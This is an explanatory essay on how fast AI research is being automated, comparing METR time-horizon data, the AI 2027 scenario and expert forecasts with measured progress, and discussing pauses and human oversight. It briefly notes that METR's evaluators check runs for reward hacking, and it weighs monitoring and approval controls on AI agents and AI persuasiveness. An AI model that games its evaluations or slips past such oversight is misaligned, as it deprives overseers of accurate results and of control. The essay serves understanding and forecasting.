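Institutions delay an action most when it needs the consent of many people outside the organisation that wants to take it. Improving AI software needs little outside consent, so it is among the activities that institutions delay least. An agent that rewrites training code on its company's own computers needs only the company's approval, not a licence, a customer or planning permission. AI companies have already handed part of their code review to AI.

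Narayanan and Kapoor, who are generally optimistic about human control, expect that requiring people to approve every action would fail in most settings, because either reviewers would approve actions without checking them or a less careful competitor would win. A person who has to approve 400 changes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and automatic stops, which resemble the controls that financial regulators chose.

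Competition can also reward caution. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Waymo moved carefully and became the market leader, while Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This reward depends on the public seeing accidents and a regulator being able to revoke a licence. A research agent's mistakes inside a company may stay hidden from the public and regulators, so the example is less reassuring in that case.

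Another weakness is that AI may help change people's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The prediction may survive, since giving to charity is not clearly against a donor's interests. Even so, a limit that depends on people's consent is weaker if AI is unusually good at obtaining it.

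Institutions seem likely to cancel much of the speed-up in medicine, construction and public administration for years, but only a little of it in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues note that regulation might keep some work with people even if AI could do it as well and as cheaply. No existing rule reserves AI research for people, though governments could write one.

### A slowdown by choice

Little outside the companies slows their research automatically, so someone would have to decide to slow it. Anthropic writes that more time to deal with the consequences of AI would probably be good, and that it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. According to The Next Web, however, in February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Claims Journal reported that in November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked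 a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models at five companies.

Anthropic says a credible pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country, agreed conditions for starting and ending it, someone to settle disputes, and a way to check that everyone has stopped. Checking is especially hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and chips have many ordinary uses, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. One company could pause alone immediately, but that would mostly change who is in front.

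Delay also has drawbacks. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slower change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving current arrangements for their own sake. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. A pause in AI research could postpone useful medicines along with dangerous systems, so its value depends on what people do with the time.

Countries have built ways to verify arms agreements before, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but Anthropic notes that the necessary equipment and trust took decades to develop. A company that trains three generations of models a year would train 30 in a decade.

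## Forecasts, and whether progress has outrun them

How long institutions have to adapt, whether a decade or only a year or two, depends on how fast AI improves. Some forecasts have now reached their target dates and can be compared with what happened. A fair test needs a stated expectation, a date and a measure, and time horizons, which METR has tracked since March 2025, come closest to providing all three.

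### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled people to do most of its test tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the usual horizon as the point where this curve crosses 50%. A simple version of the curve is

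P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks.

The horizon is much shorter when more reliability is required. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours but an 80% horizon of one hour. Those figures imply a k of about 0.53 and a 37% chance of success on a task that takes a person 40 hours.

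Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, where a program can check the result. METR found similar growth in other fields, but it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The people it times are also new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. The tests do not measure whether AI could soon replace much of the office workforce, though people often share METR's chart to suggest that it may, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes.

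### The trend against its own forecast

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which estimated in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model then had a horizon of about an hour. By early 2026 the doubling time looked closer to four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put it at 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

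The blog post *METR Time Horizons* points out that the original report also mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. The table shows the time horizon each rate would have given for November 2026, starting from one hour in March 2025.

| Doubling time | Horizon expected 20 months later |
|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's main estimate) | 7 hours |
| 5 months | 16 hours |
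| 4 months | 32 hours |
| 3 months | 102 hours |
| Measured in November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

Progress beat METR's main estimate, which was based on the seven-month doubling trend, by a factor of almost four, but it was well within the range METR had mentioned as possible. Forecasters who relied on the handful of recent data points had reason to expect this faster progress.

In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* also offered a best guess that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, as companies ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning. It sketched a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. The November figure shows no slowdown so far.

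Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 show how hard it is to know when to abandon a trend. On January 14, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours by the estimate Cotra used. In March, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and raised it to more than 100 hours. With a month of the year left, the January forecast looks more accurate than the March one.

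That conclusion could change, because METR replaced its tasks in between. The old set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the new one includes much longer tasks. Public models may also trail the models companies use internally.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could still distort the trend.

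### A forecast of threefold acceleration

Longer time horizons do not prove that AI is speeding up AI research. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about this speedup more directly in a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with proven records in forecasting competitions. The question used effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If a model is trained with twice the compute, using algorithms that need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold.

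Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it did from 2018 to 2024. For example, if it grew tenfold a year over those six years, it grew a millionfold in total. Matching that in two years would take thousandfold growth each year. The experts gave a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters 8%.

The two groups' forecasts came closer when they imagined AI beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. Both groups thought that beating people at day-long research tasks would reveal little, since many of them expected it by 2027. Medians from such small groups can shift with a few answers, and on several questions participants' estimates differed by orders of magnitude.

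Nobody has measured effective compute in the way the question requires. The nearest evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. That seems to fall short of threefold, but progress was already quick in those years. *METR Time Horizons* reports that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. Combining the two increases would put Anthropic at nearly four times the pace before that, and METR's lower estimate, which includes all developers, at 2.8 times.

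So an outcome that both groups considered unlikely may be close. The calculation is rough because it treats index points as a substitute for effective compute, and it assumes the pace will last for two years. The speed-up since 2024 may also be narrow. Epoch AI found it on three measures that focus on programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train models on the results.

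### What 25 researchers expected

The people who build these systems disagree as well. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, in August and September 2025. They found seven through published papers, eight through conference workshops and ten through their own contacts or other participants' recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics.

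All but two of the researchers interviewed were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as the natural consequence of automating AI research, though this does not mean they predicted one. In 16 of the interviews, researchers expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, and 11 mentioned compute as a possible limit. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

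Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. To explain the disagreement, sceptics pointed out that companies have to impress investors, and company researchers replied that academics had not watched the progress from inside. One participant said that academics who raised the subject risked looking like cranks. That may be changing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has well-known academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its authors, alongside staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

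Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can produce any number of ideas.

One company researcher named a milestone that others can check, a 40-hour time horizon, and guessed that it might take another five doublings. At seven months per doubling, models would have reached it in the summer of 2028. On the November 2026 trend, public models would reach it in about January 2027.

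The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. The sample was not random, one author identified the themes alone, and Claude sorted participants' positions into categories. Seventeen participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their best research systems for internal or government use. If they are right, outsiders who check forecasts against public models will underestimate progress.

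### Grading the dated predictions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is an unusually specific scenario in which AI automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The writers considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In February 2026, two of the writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, when they had more data. At that pace, a development that the scenario places 12 months ahead would take 16 months.

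| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading AI company in June | OpenAI reached it by October |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI company | About $20 billion at OpenAI |

Forecasters in a separate survey made similar mistakes. They predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench, a well-known test, for the end of 2025, but the best model scored 81%. They also expected the leading companies to earn only about half of what they did that year.

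Some of the grades depend on how progress is compared with the forecast. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by one version of the forecast, but at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the curve the authors first published, which contained an error. AI's contribution to research fell behind schedule mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

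Company leaders have also expected progress too soon. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Claude's share of Anthropic's own code was above 90% in September 2026, a year after the end of that window. Anthropic was also an early and heavy user of AI for coding.

In October 2025 OpenAI set itself the goal of an automated research intern by September 2026, and it announced that September that it had succeeded. The expectation and the date were clear, but the result is hard to check because "intern" is a loose measure and the company graded itself. In October 2026 its agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, a level of performance that would satisfy some intern supervisors but not others. The next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will need a better definition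 if outsiders are to judge it.

### From behind schedule to ahead of it

The *AI 2027* team has changed its forecasts several times since. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August the team was somewhat less confident in time horizons as a guide. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) argued that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

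The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using METR's study of Anthropic, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI.

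Test scores and valuations were behind the scenario, while AI's contribution to research appears to be ahead of it. The research measurement is the weakest of the three because it depends on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If AI caused only 40%, the speed-up would be about 1.4 times, which would be much less surprising.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the charts behind such forecasts overstate what AI can do in real work. He compared them with OpenAI's and Google's records of their own agents. Extrapolating METR's chart gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work.

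Some of this gap comes from requiring a high success rate. If 15% of the tasks that staff hand over are impossible as stated, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The gap looks smaller at a 50% success rate. Agents that finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks have a horizon of perhaps two or three hours, roughly a tenth of the 27 hours in METR's tests.

If both horizons grow at the same rate, even a large gap between them means a fairly short delay. With a doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold gap puts real work about one year behind, and a 133-fold gap about two. Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, but if the slower growth continued, the gap would keep widening and the delay would be much longer.

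### Where forecasters stand now

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in October 2025 that AI was improving "bits of the next AI" but not yet itself, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* Clark has since estimated a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how METR's findings led many others to reconsider. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He changed his position in November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and a major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious on November 27 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. METR's *Notes* summarise a model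 that its researcher Thomas Kwa had built before METR's study, a simpler version of the *AI 2027* team's model.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 |
| Clark | A 60% chance of AI that can build its own successor by the end of 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI equal to the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and to the best experts in every field by 2030 |
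| Kwa's model, February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated by about 2032 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | A 20% chance before 2029 of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert, and a median of 2040 for full automation |

These forecasts conflict less than they appear to. Someone could accept both Clark's 60% and Erdil's 20% by believing that an AI able to build its successor would have only a one-in-three chance of setting off an explosion before 2029. Compute shortages or diminishing returns could keep the chance that low. But Erdil's median of 2040 is hard to reconcile with Patel's 2030.

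A single outcome will not show who forecasts best. If the threefold acceleration in METR's pilot happens, that will favour the experts' 20% over the superforecasters' 8% by 2.5 to 1. If it doesn't, that will favour the superforecasters by only 1.15 to 1, which is almost no evidence. A long series of short-term forecasts, such as yearly predictions of time horizons, would separate good forecasters from lucky ones much sooner.

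### Faster models and faster action

Longer time horizons do not by themselves speed up work in the world, and METR's own testing is an example. The roughly 1,000 runs needed to measure a model should take about a day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to check for reward hacking. A model that worked ten times faster would shorten the evaluation by less than a day.

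Test results can also overstate how well AI does real work. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the organisation's standard for its employees, including the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This gap between test results and real work helps explain how time horizons could grow so fast while most executives saw no effect on productivity.

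Participants in METR's pilot disagreed most about how much advances in AI models would change the world. They estimated the chances of extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when METR asked them to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration in AI progress, but the gap remained. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI could do almost anything people can. Many superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit its effects.
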